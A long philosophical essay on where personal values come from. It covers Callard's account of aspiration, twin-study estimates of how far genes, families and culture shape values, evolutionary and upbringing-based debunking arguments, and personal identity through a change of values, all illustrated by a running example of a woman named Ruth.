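The critics seem to be right about the reasons, but this damages Callard's account less than they suggest. The puzzle of self-creation assumes that a value either follows from what Ruth already cares about or has no basis in it. If she can grasp a value in part, the value can grow from an interest too slight to commit her to it, and the puzzle no longer arises.

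Wolfson says that slight interest comes from outside the person, and Callard agrees in her book that aspirants do not start the process themselves. Ruth did not choose to be intrigued by her teacher's face, so she can take over the making of her values but cannot begin it from nothing. Callard also thinks aspirants depend heavily on other people. Katsafanas notices that the learner in each of Callard's examples has models who already hold the value, and he wonders about someone who aspires to value what nobody else does. Wolfson mentions the blind blues musician Paul Pena, who came across Tuvan throat singing and taught himself the technique and the language.

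### When the later self approves

Ruth would also like to know whether the change will be an improvement. She could ask people who have made it, but Paul's vampires are all enthusiastic about being vampires, and their enthusiasm may be only an effect of the bite. Suppose the conservatoire is a sect. Its director keeps the students short of sleep and away from their families, and after a year they all say that they had never been alive before. Ruth at fifty would say the same, but as in Carlsmith's example of the brainwasher, her gratitude alone could not show that the change was for the better.

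Callard's answer, from an interview for 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, is that something counts as aspiration only if its object is actually valuable. She gives the reason in *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book. Aspiration is a kind of learning, and people cannot learn what is not there. Someone who works hard at becoming a gangster may be ambitious, but if the life he reaches has no value, he never aspired to it. The sect's recruits would not be aspirants either, if what they come to love is worthless.

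On this answer, Ruth at fifty is right about the songs because they are good and she has learned to hear that they are, not because she comes later or because she is Ruth. A subjectivist can't give this explanation, for the reason Enoch gave about idealised selves.

The condition also doesn't give Ruth a test she can apply at forty. A recruit to the sect may also have glimpsed something, admire people who seem to understand it and blame himself for not understanding it yet. Callard describes aspirants as needy and vulnerable to other people's assessments of whether they are getting it right, which makes them easy to exploit. Ruth could make two checks, though neither is conclusive. She could look for former students who finished the course and went back to hymns. If they can still explain what they learned to hear in Schoenberg, that is better evidence than the praise of those who stayed.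 She could also ask whether the director's methods would have produced the same devotion to any composer.

Wolfson thinks Callard's exclusion of gangsters is moralistic and unnecessary. A young man might come to value the Mafia's code of silence by much the same steps as Ruth comes to value Schoenberg, and Wolfson would be content to call the code one of the man's values. He is right that the steps can be the same. But without the exclusion, calling a change aspirational would no longer imply that it was an improvement.

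Aspiration may be more helpful on ownership. Callard borrows from Joseph Raz the idea that a change is a person's own work if she makes it because she sees a reason to be in the changed condition. Callard also holds people responsible for coming to value good things to the extent that they aspired to. That would explain why Ruth's love of Schoenberg is her own in a way that Beth's implanted love of work is not. But aspiration can hardly be the only way to own a value, since it leaves out the sudden love for a newborn that Arpaly described. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) traces people's openness to such changes to their vulnerability, dependence and affliction, which they need not have chosen.

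Aspiration also fits badly with Frankfurt's demand for wholeheartedness. In *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?*, Payne (2026) argues that aspirants cannot be wholehearted because they have to work through conflicts between their old values and the ones they are acquiring. For Frankfurt, loving oneself involves loving wholeheartedly whatever one loves, so he would have to deny that aspiring can be a form of self-love. Yet taking trouble over the person one will become looks like a clear case of it. The same difficulty arises for ownership. When Ruth practises Schoenberg on Thursday night, part of her wishes she were singing hymns, but it would be strange to say that the effort isn't hers.

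## How much genes, families and culture explain differences in values

Another student at the conservatoire might watch the same teacher listen to the same songs and feel no curiosity about them. Psychologists have mostly studied why people care about different things by comparing twins, and Miller relied on such research to argue against shard theory. Twin studies explain differences between people within one population, which is a narrower question than where values come from.

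Most of this research uses a model of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite each other. One axis runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (conformity, tradition and security). The other runs from self-transcendence (benevolence, or concern for the people around you, and universalism, or concern for everyone) to self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism, the tenth value, falls between openness and self-enhancement. Ruth's caution and sense of duty belong under conservation, and her plan to start again as a musician under openness.

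The usual questionnaire describes people, such as someone who thinks it very important to help those around her, and respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" for each one. Researchers often subtract each respondent's average answer from her scores, so that the results reflect her priorities rather than how readily she agrees with things. The scores are only a rough guide to values, because a child who says helping matters to her may not act on it.

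### The arithmetic of twins

Identical twins have practically the same gene variants. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, the standard method attributes the extra similarity to genes.

The method divides the differences between people into three parts that add up to 1. *A* is the genetic part, or heritability. *C* is the shared environment, meaning anything apart from genes that makes children from the same home alike. *E* is the non-shared environment, meaning anything that makes them differ, and it includes errors of measurement. The correlations between twins are then:

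*r*(identical) = *A* + *C*

*r*(fraternal) = ½*A* + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½*A*, so *A* is twice the difference between the correlations. Suppose the correlation in how much twins value conformity is 0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Then *A* = 2(0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30, *C* = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and *E* = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

The labels can mislead. If Ruth became devout and her brother rebellious because of their mother's threats, the threats would count as non-shared environment, even though both children heard them.

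### What the twin studies found

In *Beyond culture and the family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but this range overstates genetic influence because it covers only statistically significant estimates, leaving out values for which a study found no genetic influence. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

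Results vary across three studies of children. The earliest, *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath, 2011), used questionnaires from 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015) studied 174 Israeli twin pairs aged seven. The children sorted twenty cartoon stickers by importance and could put only two in the top group.

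In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) surveyed 399 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11, along with 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers.

| Study | Values | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knafo and Spinath | Openness versus conservation | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
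| Knafo and Spinath | Self-transcendence versus self-enhancement | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Kandler and colleagues | Openness versus conservation | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Kandler and colleagues | Self-transcendence versus self-enhancement | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | Self-transcendence | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | Self-enhancement | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | Conservation | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |
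| Uzefovsky and colleagues | Openness to change | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The two German studies agree closely, but they share an author, a questionnaire and an age range, so this is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated teams. The Israeli result for openness is the obvious exception. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that adults control most of what seven-year-olds get to explore, so genetic differences in curiosity may show only later.

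Chance is another possible explanation. The Israeli sample had only 62 identical pairs and 112 fraternal ones, so an estimate of 0.30 from the simple formula would have a margin of error of more than 0.5 in either direction.

Results for single values are even less consistent across studies. Achievement was the most heritable of the eight values that Kandler and colleagues measured, at 0.47. But in *Phenotypic genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008) found a genetic influence on every value except achievement among Australian adults.

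### Do parents pass on their values?

Comparing twins with each other cannot show why children resemble their parents, so Kandler and colleagues included the parents. A parent and child share half their genetic variants, so genes alone should produce a correlation between them of about half the heritability, or slightly more if the parents resemble each other. For conformity, heritability was 0.27 and the correlation between husbands and wives was 0.19. The expected correlation from genes alone is therefore ½ × 0.27 × 1.19, or about 0.16. The actual correlations between parent and child, after correction for age and sex, ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, which left no resemblance for the parents' teaching or example to explain.

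On average across the eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and direct transmission from parents accounted for 1%. Another 7% came from influences that twins shared with each other but not with their parents, perhaps friends.

The low correlations are evidence against parental influence even if the genetic estimates are unreliable. If mothers' and daughters' conformity scores correlate at only 0.1, a mother's score barely helps predict her daughter's, whatever causes the resemblance.

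But parents could have a large influence without making their children resemble them. Kandler and colleagues mention research showing that parents distinguish their own values from those they want their children to adopt. Two children may also interpret the same lesson differently, as Grusec and Goodnow's account would predict, and the lesson's effect would then count as part of the non-shared environment.

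Religion provides the best evidence that the home matters. Uzefovsky and colleagues found that children from religious families valued conservation more and openness less. Seven-year-olds do not choose how observant their family is, so the team infers that religion promotes these values and does not only attract people who already hold them. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since parents and children might share genes that incline them towards conservation.

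The family's religion predicted conservation, which is compatible with the estimate of zero for the shared environment if the effect is small. A feature of the home that correlates at 0.2 with a value explains only 4% of the differences in it, and a study of 174 pairs could easily miss an effect that small.

The influence of the home on religion seems to fade with age. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* describes a study in which men with an average age of 33 rated how religious they were now and how religious they had been growing up. Genes explained 12% of the differences in adolescence and 44% in adulthood, while the part explained by the shared environment fell from 56% to 18%. But the figures for adolescence depend on the men's memories. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed the same twins over time and found a smaller change in religious values, with genes rising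 from 29% to 41% and the shared environment falling from 44% to 37%.

The most informative recent study, *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025), analysed political attitudes in 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Authoritarianism means a preference for obedience, order and established conventions, and social dominance means a preference for some groups ranking above others. Apart from passing on genes, parents influenced their children's authoritarianism but had no noticeable effect on their preference for social dominance. In addition, about 17% of the differences in authoritarianism arose because parents who pass on genes that favour it also tend to provide a home that encourages it. Kandler, Instinske and Bell suggest that families have to agree about obedience and rules to live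 together, whereas views about rival groups matter mostly outside the home.

They had also predicted that the genetic share would increase with age, as it should if many people were like Byrnes's imaginary Alice, who took to authoritarian ideas only after her sheltered childhood. They found no significant increase, though they note that their samples may have been too small to detect one. Instead, influences that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings became more important for authoritarianism with age. These may include talking about politics together and having the same friends.

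### How far to trust the estimates

The standard method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'. Critics doubt this, since parents may treat identical twins more alike and the twins may spend more time together. A small violation changes the estimate a lot because the formula doubles the difference between the two correlations. If such treatment raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.35 to 0.40 in the earlier example, the true heritability would be 0.20, not 0.30.

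A blog essay, *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, reports that when a Danish study of how long people stay in education dropped the assumption, its heritability estimate fell from 41% to 10%. The lower estimate depends on another assumption, that twins share no more of their environment with their nieces and nephews than the twins' spouses do.

Defenders of the method can reply that parents often treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, which is partly an effect of their genes. They can also point to studies of twins raised apart. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*, Waller, Kojetin and colleagues (1990) tested 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs raised apart, along with twins raised together, and estimated heritabilities of about 50% across five measures of religious interests and values.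 This is useful evidence, but the sample of separated twins was small, and even separated twins usually grow up in the same society.

Assortative mating, the tendency of people to marry others like themselves, also complicates these estimates. If couples resemble each other genetically, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants. If they share 60%, the difference of 0.15 between the correlations is 0.4*A* instead of 0.5*A*, so heritability rises to 0.375 and the shared environment drops to 0.025. Ignoring assortative mating would then make the home look more important than it is. But couples may also resemble each other because they come from similar backgrounds. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes a Norwegian study of education in which allowing for this lowered heritability from 50% to 44%.

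Cultural transmission can also look like genetic inheritance. If children learn roughly equally from both parents, the resemblance between relatives may weaken as they become more distantly related, much as it would if genes were responsible. Separating the two then requires families in which a child's genes and upbringing come from different people, as in adoption. The same essay recounts a reanalysis of American IQ scores from 1979 that included adopted children. The twin comparison alone gave a heritability of 0.56, while the full set of relatives gave 0.33 for genes and 0.27 for cultural transmission.

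This objection cannot by itself explain why identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, because twins of either kind learn from the same parents. It is a bigger problem for conclusions about why children resemble their parents. If unequal treatment has inflated the heritability of conformity, genes account for less of the resemblance between parent and child than Kandler and colleagues supposed, and teaching may explain some of it.

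Poor measurement has the opposite effect, because random errors make twins look less alike and count as non-shared environment. When Kandler and colleagues corrected for these errors, the average genetic share of the eight values rose from 0.26 to 0.37, and the non-shared environmental share fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

DNA studies could settle some of these disputes. Siblings inherit different variants from the same parents by chance, so comparing them requires few assumptions about the environment. For education, such comparisons give heritabilities of 9% to 17% with wide margins of error, far below most twin estimates. But education is not a value, and families may affect it more than they affect conformity, so we can't assume that twin studies overstate the heritability of conformity by as much. There appears to be no large DNA study of siblings that measures Schwartz's values.

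In a smaller genomic study, *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) used a polygenic score for the tendency to be anxious and easily upset. Such a score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People's scores were associated with how they prioritised values all around Schwartz's circle. This fits the suggestion that genes affect values through general temperament, but it's only one study, and an association doesn't show how genes affect values.

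### What heritability leaves out

A heritability of 0.30 for conformity means that genetic differences account for 30% of the variation in conformity among the people studied. It does not mean that 30% of Ruth's respect for rules came from her genes. She needed genes to build a brain that could learn rules and other people to supply them, and there is no way to say how much of her respect for rules each produced.

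Heritability also changes with the circumstances. In a country where half the families are strictly religious and half are secular, upbringing might explain much of the difference in piety. If every family became equally strict, children would no longer differ for that reason, and genes would account for a larger share of the remaining differences. The heritability of piety would rise even if upbringing still affected each child as strongly as before.

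The method explains differences between people, so it cannot identify the source of values that everyone shares. If all parents loved their children equally, that love would have no heritability, whether it came from genes or from teaching.

Something similar may apply to priorities that are very common but not universal. In the German families, both parents and children gave power the lowest score and benevolence one of the highest. Kandler and colleagues take this as support for the idea that societies teach everyone to rank values that help people live together above those that cause conflict. The pattern is consistent with that idea, but we would also expect it if natural selection had given nearly everyone a concern for their companions.

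### Differences between societies and generations

Twins in these studies almost always grow up in the same country at the same time, so anything that affects the whole country equally raises or lowers everyone's score without making any pair more alike relative to their neighbours.

Suppose the correlations of 0.40 and 0.25 hold in each of two countries of equal size, but the countries' average scores for valuing conformity differ by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary within each country). A researcher who pooled the twins would find correlations of 0.52 and 0.40, because the twins in each pair would share their country's higher or lower average. Heritability would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and the shared environment would rise from 0.10 to 0.28, even though nothing inside either country had changed.

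Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Worldwide Well-Being* that twin studies within countries find almost no effect of shared environments on happiness, but leave out the differences in average happiness between nations. They therefore combined national averages with twin results to estimate the causes of differences across the whole world. A similar calculation for values would be useful, but it would not prove that the gaps between countries were cultural, because the method counts as environment anything that identical and fraternal twins share equally.

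Researchers who study whole societies tend to give culture a much larger role. *Cultural Foundations of the Second Demographic Transition* (2025), on the move towards later marriage and smaller families, draws on accounts in which culture has an old layer that families hand down and a newer one that responds to current events. In these accounts, people interpret new ideas through the old layer. The paper attributes the similarity between parents and children to teaching, example and social pressure, the explanation that Kandler and colleagues question. Teaching could still maintain a difference between two societies even if it explained little of the difference between neighbours, because neighbours mostly teach the same things.

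A trait can also be highly heritable within a population and still change a lot from one generation to the next. Twin studies estimate the heritability of height at 70% to 80%, yet people in many countries are several centimetres taller than their great-grandparents were, mostly because of better food and health. The changes in norms that Hanson calls cultural drift have likewise been much too fast for genetic change to explain.

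It is harder to say how much of the gap between the old and the young is generational. In the German study, children scored 4.8 out of 6 for hedonism and their parents about 3.6. Kandler and colleagues removed such differences from the scores before estimating the effects of genes, so their estimates don't explain the gap. The gap also doesn't show that German culture has become more hedonistic. According to *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026), young people generally care more about excitement and pleasure, and older people more about security and tradition. Researchers would have to question several generations at the same age to separate the effects of generation from those of age.

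### What this means for selection and upbringing

None of these figures shows that natural selection produced people's values. If selection had strongly favoured a value, it might have removed most of the genetic variants that worked against it, leaving the value with low heritability. Heritable differences matter more for Hanson's forecast, because a wish for many children can spread through the generations only if children tend to inherit it, through genes or culture.

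Twin studies weaken the upbringing account in one respect. Among ordinary families in one country, differences in how parents raise their children seem to explain little of why some children value adventure and others obedience. Religion and, on the 2025 evidence, authoritarianism are partial exceptions.

Learning itself is much less affected. In most studies, the non-shared environment accounts for the largest share of the differences. This includes friends, teachers, accidents and each child's own experience of the same home. Pope and Turner can therefore still say that people build their values from their own rewards. But they cannot count all of that share as evidence for their theory, because it also includes measurement error and random differences in brain development.

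These averages are a rough guide for Ruth. Her piety is more likely than her caution to come partly from her parents' teaching, because twin studies find that the home affects religion more than most other values. But she can't infer from averages how her mother's threats affected her in particular.

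## Whether a value's origin is a reason to doubt it

Suppose Ruth did learn that she would never have become devout without her mother's threats. She would have to decide whether to be less sure of her faith. An argument that a belief or value loses support once we know its origin is called a debunking argument. The best-known recent ones start from evolution and concern nearly all human values.

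### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is valuable do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. For a realist, cruelty would be bad even if everybody admired it and would still admire it after any amount of reflection. Railton's theory is not realist in this sense, because what is good for Lonnie depends on what a fully informed Lonnie would want.

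Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs and attacked their young. Street thinks selection worked on simple tendencies rather than whole moral judgements. An example is a chimpanzee's feeling that it should help another that has groomed it. She thinks our considered judgements would have been different if these tendencies had been. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them. The twin studies hardly affect this premise, because it concerns values that nearly everyone shares.

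A realist has to say how natural selection is related to the truth about value. If the two are unrelated, Street says, our situation is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. People might have ended up with true values by chance, but there are so many possible values that this would be extraordinary luck. So if there is no relation, most of our values are probably mistaken.

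The realist may answer that people can also reflect on their values and correct for the influence of natural selection. Street replies that reflection only tests some value judgements against others. If selection distorted the judgements people started with, then both the judgements they test and the ones they test them against are distorted.

The other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. Parfit suggested to Street that humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one, which she calls the adaptive link account, is better. On that account, value judgements spread because they led our ancestors to respond usefully to their circumstances, as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they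 should care for their children tended to do so, and so left more descendants. Saying that their judgement was true adds nothing to this explanation.

The adaptive link account also explains cases that the realist's hypothesis explains poorly. People readily favour their own group, and a realist who thinks outsiders matter just as much can't say that this tendency spread because it was accurate. Street's argument does not give us reason to doubt ordinary perception, though. An ancestor who believed that a predator was coming gained from the belief because there really was one.

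Realists sometimes compare knowledge of value to astrophysics, which people can do using abilities that evolved for other reasons. Street doubts that anything as specialised as a grasp of independent values could be a pure by-product of selection, any more than a fully developed eye could. The comparison with an eye works only if recognising value takes a special faculty. If general reasoning were enough, the ability to recognise value could more plausibly be a by-product, but people would still need some sound values to reason from, and realists would have to explain where those came from.

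### A pill about Napoleon

In *The Evolution of Morality*, also from 2006, the philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the worry with a pill. You believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, and then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. You should stop being confident until you have checked, because you would have had the belief whatever happened in the battle, though the discovery does not show that Napoleon won. In another version, the pill is what makes people have any beliefs about Napoleon at all. Joyce thinks natural selection gave us moral concepts in a similar way, and that our moral beliefs are therefore unjustified unless we can find other support for them.

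You can check a belief about the battle of Waterloo in a library, but it is much less clear how anyone could check whether parents owe more to their own children, since every argument on the subject relies on some other moral judgement. Joyce takes this as a reason to doubt such beliefs. Many realists instead suspect the argument, because it demands that we check moral beliefs without relying on other moral beliefs. They think nobody could meet the equivalent demand in any field, so it would discredit far more than morality.

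### Replies from realists

David Enoch, the realist who asked why subjectivists should idealise, has the best-known reply to Street. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection gave people attitudes that tend to promote survival, so their attitudes tend to favour something good, even though neither the attitudes nor the truths about value produced the other. Philosophers call this a third-factor account because a third thing, here survival, is connected to both and explains why they match.

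Street objects that the account assumes one of the value judgements under suspicion. The people who evolved like lions could assume that it is good for a man to leave many descendants, and conclude that selection had guided them to the truth about killing infants. Realists answer that some circularity is unavoidable, since nobody can defend eyesight without relying on the senses. That is true, but an investigation of eyesight can reveal errors, such as our misjudging colours at dusk. It is hard to see how Enoch's reasoning could show the lion-like people that they had gone wrong.

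Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, does not assume that the starting judgement is true. He considers what follows if a normative claim, roughly that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, selection made people's values roughly right by leading them to enjoy and value many of the same things, so the realist can explain why those values match the truth. If it is false, our values are mostly mistaken, and a realist should accept the sceptical result. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about knowledge that realists already had. This seems right, though a realist who didn't know whether the claim was true would have little reason to feel reassured.

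In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the hypothesis that Street rejects. He argues that the three main objections to it are flawed and that it is less implausible than most philosophers have assumed.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, sets out another common objection to Street's argument, that it proves too much. Selection presumably shaped people's sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, just as it shaped their sense of good reasons to act. If the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief. Whether fossils are evidence for evolution would then depend on our attitudes, which sounds absurd. Street accepts the extension and says in a note that she thinks it can be made to work. Someone who finds the extended conclusion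 incredible can reasonably treat it as evidence that the original argument contains a mistake, even if they can't find the mistake.

Pain is perhaps the hardest case for her, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Her reply depends on what the realist means by "pain". If it is a sensation that people could in principle enjoy, then a patient who came to like it would have no reason to get rid of the sensation itself. If it has to be a sensation that the sufferer is unreflectively inclined to avoid, then its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. But realists such as Parfit and Nagel could accept the second point. They need pain to be bad regardless of people's judgements about it, and this can be true even if pain is bad only because it hurts.

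### When values depend on valuers

Street concludes that values exist because creatures value things, and that nothing was valuable before life began. On her view, broken bones are bad because we are disposed to think they are bad and would still think so after testing that judgement against our other judgements.

The dilemma cannot be used directly against someone who already believes that value depends on people's attitudes. It relies on a gap between what selection led people to value and what is really valuable, and requires an explanation of how the two could have come to match. On this view, whatever shaped the attitudes also shaped what is valuable, so their overlap needs no luck or special ability. This holds whatever the scientific explanation of the attitudes, because truths about value depend on the attitudes people have, in Street's words, "however we originally came to have them".

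People can still be mistaken, as on Railton's theory. On the version of the view that Street uses as her example, a man who thinks strangers deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up that judgement after making all his value judgements consistent with one another and with the facts.

The result does not support Hanson's selection extreme, which uses causal origins to decide which choices are errors. Selection helps to explain both the man's prejudice and his love for his children, but on Street's view that explanation does not support or discredit either one.

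One objection is that Street must have relied on her own evolved values to reach her theory of value, which would make the theory as suspect as realism. Street replies that an alien with quite different values, but who understood the idea of value, could follow her argument and accept its conclusion without sharing any of our views about bones or children. But she assumes the alien would share our standards for good evidence, which she thinks a similar argument threatens.

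### Oxford and Harvard

Street notes that her dilemma can be raised about causes of our values other than evolution. It applies to any cause whose influence is extensive enough to threaten widespread error, if the best explanation of that influence does not mention independent truths about value. Upbringing is an obvious candidate.

The best-known example of this worry concerns a belief rather than a value. In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the same arguments. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of what the words mean. A synthetic truth also depends on how the world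 is. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) quotes Cohen's admission that in some sense he accepts the distinction because he went to Oxford. He finds this disturbing because having studied there is "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in this position could be glad of his good luck, because if Cohen's arguments are good, they remain good no matter how he came across them. Vavova thinks this cannot be right in general. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine's capital.

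White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more sceptical that the origins of a belief raise a special problem. Like Klement, he points out that the cause of a belief can also be good grounds for it. He suspects that the worry in Cohen's case really comes from disagreement. Equally clever people at Harvard have looked at the same arguments and think Cohen is wrong, and their disagreement would matter even if nobody knew where they had studied.

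Vavova replies that the worry can arise even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, their agreement would not be reassuring. She thinks disagreement and suspicious origins can both give us evidence that we have made a mistake.

In her main example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues was convinced. You can't tell which half you were in. It would be irrational to conclude that, because pet therapy works, you must have been in the half without cues.

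Vavova treats the chance that you saw the cues as one half, for simplicity. The chance may be higher, because you already know that you were convinced. Suppose everyone who saw the cues found the data convincing, but only half of those who didn't see them did. Out of 100 participants, 50 would be convinced with the cues and 25 without them, so a convinced participant would have a two-in-three chance of having seen them.

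Like anyone, the experimenter might also have been exposed to hidden cues at some time in her life, but she can ignore that possibility because she has no evidence that it happened. Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. The fact that a person could have believed otherwise does not by itself give them such a reason.

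She applies this to several versions of Cohen's story. If he thinks Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, the pattern suggests that one of them was misleading its students. He has no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should become less confident. But suppose he knows that Harvard's best-known philosopher was irresistibly charismatic and that his own teacher at Oxford was dull. Harvard's students would then be more likely to have adopted their teacher's opinion uncritically, and Cohen might be entitled to keep his own.

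White had resisted the demand for independent support because he thought it led to general scepticism. Nobody has an independent reason to think that she isn't a brain in a vat, for instance, since everything she could appeal to is already in question. Vavova avoids this with a weaker requirement. A person has to revise her belief only if she has independent evidence that she is unreliable, and doesn't need to show independently that she is reliable.

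The same point creates a problem for evolutionary debunking, as Vavova has argued elsewhere. People can't check whether selection has misled them about value without some idea of what is valuable. If they set aside every value judgement, they have nothing to compare with what selection favours, so they can't find a mismatch. If they keep some judgements, such as that suffering is bad, they may find that selection has left them with fairly accurate views about value. The debunking argument is much more convincing on particular questions where selection may have misled them, such as how much strangers matter.

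### From beliefs to values

Cohen and his counterpart at Harvard can't both be right about the distinction, but people with different values need not contradict each other. If Ruth had grown up next to a chess club instead of in a church choir, she might have loved chess and cared little for music. This gives her no reason to think loving music is a mistake, because both may be worth loving. A value that includes a claim about what everyone should do is different. If Ruth thinks all doctors owe a debt to the towns that raised them, and colleagues who grew up in cities think none do, a realist will say somebody is wrong, and she has the same reason to worry as Cohen.

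Some philosophers hold that, even with beliefs, the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. One of Gideon Rosen's examples is a divided jury, whose members can reasonably reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Vavova answers that people who disagree in this way can still get evidence that they have broken their own standards, perhaps through bias or wishful thinking. This answer also applies to values, including on Street's view. If what is valuable for Ruth depends on what she would endorse after reflection, she can be wrong about what she would endorse, and a value's origin can be evidence about it.

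Suppose she meets twenty people whose parents also threatened them to make them pray, and seventeen gave up their faith once the fear had gone. This gives her an independent reason to suspect that her own faith would not survive reflection, though a weaker one if she has already spent years without the fear and still prays. The threats may also have bypassed her judgement in Mele's sense, but that bears on the separate question of whether the faith is her own.

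Carlsmith describes a woman who would reject her passion for a cause if she learned that it came from wanting to impress a friend. This example is harder to interpret. If she discovers that she loses interest whenever the friend is away, then she never cared about the cause for its own sake, and she has learned what she values without finding anything wrong with it. But the wish to impress may only have sparked her interest, and by now she may work for the cause when nobody is watching and feel sick when it suffers a defeat. If she still disowns her passion, she must object to the origin itself.

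That objection rests on another value. Perhaps she thinks convictions should not come from vanity, or wants to be someone who makes up her own mind. That value has an origin too. Suppose she learned to admire independence from a teacher whose approval she badly wanted. If a wish to impress discredits every value it produces, it also discredits the one she is using to reject the cause. She can reply that she has since found better reasons to admire independence, but then she should ask whether she has also found better reasons to support the cause.

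A debate about killing shows the same thing. Many people think it permissible to throw a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that the reluctance to push comes from our ancestors' experience of violence at close quarters, so we should give it little weight. Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the evolutionary story adds nothing to arguments like this. They depend on the premise that killing a man at close quarters is morally no different from killing him at a distance, and anyone who accepts that can reject the reluctance without knowing where it came from. Berker may go slightly too far, since the story could help someone notice a feature of her reaction that she had missed, though she would still have to judge whether that feature matters.

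So Ruth cannot set aside all her values while she decides which to reject for their bad origins. She may detest what her mother did, but she presumably learned to detest cruelty to children from other people, perhaps even from her mother. She can still rely on that conviction if nothing gives her reason to doubt it. It is a reason to condemn the threats, but she would need a further reason to give up prayer, such as finding that only fear had kept her praying.

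## What a change of values means for theories of personal identity

Suppose Ruth finds that only fear had kept her praying, so she stops, and she also goes into music. By fifty she has given up most of what she cared about at twenty, and her old friends say more than ever that she is a different person. The main theories of personal identity disagree about how such a change affects a person's identity.

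### How many links a person can lose

On Parfit's psychological criterion, Ruth at fifty is the same person as Ruth at twenty if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the younger Ruth in the same way. The last condition covers imaginary cases in which one person divides into two.

For Parfit, continuity requires an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Ruth is strongly connected from one day to the next if she keeps at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person keeps over a day. Parfit offers this as enough for survival, but he doesn't think anyone could plausibly define an exact minimum.

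Suppose, using invented numbers, that nearly everyone carries at least 4,000 memories, beliefs, intentions and traits over from one day to the next. The theory requires half of that, or 2,000. If Ruth woke one morning without her faith and everything that went with it, she might lose 100 connections and still have 3,900. In fact her faith faded over months, so she lost fewer than 100 on any single day. Values count as connections on this theory, but there are too few of them for their loss to break the chain.

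Simply counting psychological connections gives a person's sense of duty no more weight than her memory of yesterday's lunch, which seems wrong if we want to know how much of her is left. Parfit pays special attention to distinctive connections, such as ambitions and traits of character, rather than ones many people share, such as knowing how to swim. But values would need enormous weight for a conversion to end someone's existence, and this would imply that many ordinary religious converts did not survive their conversions.

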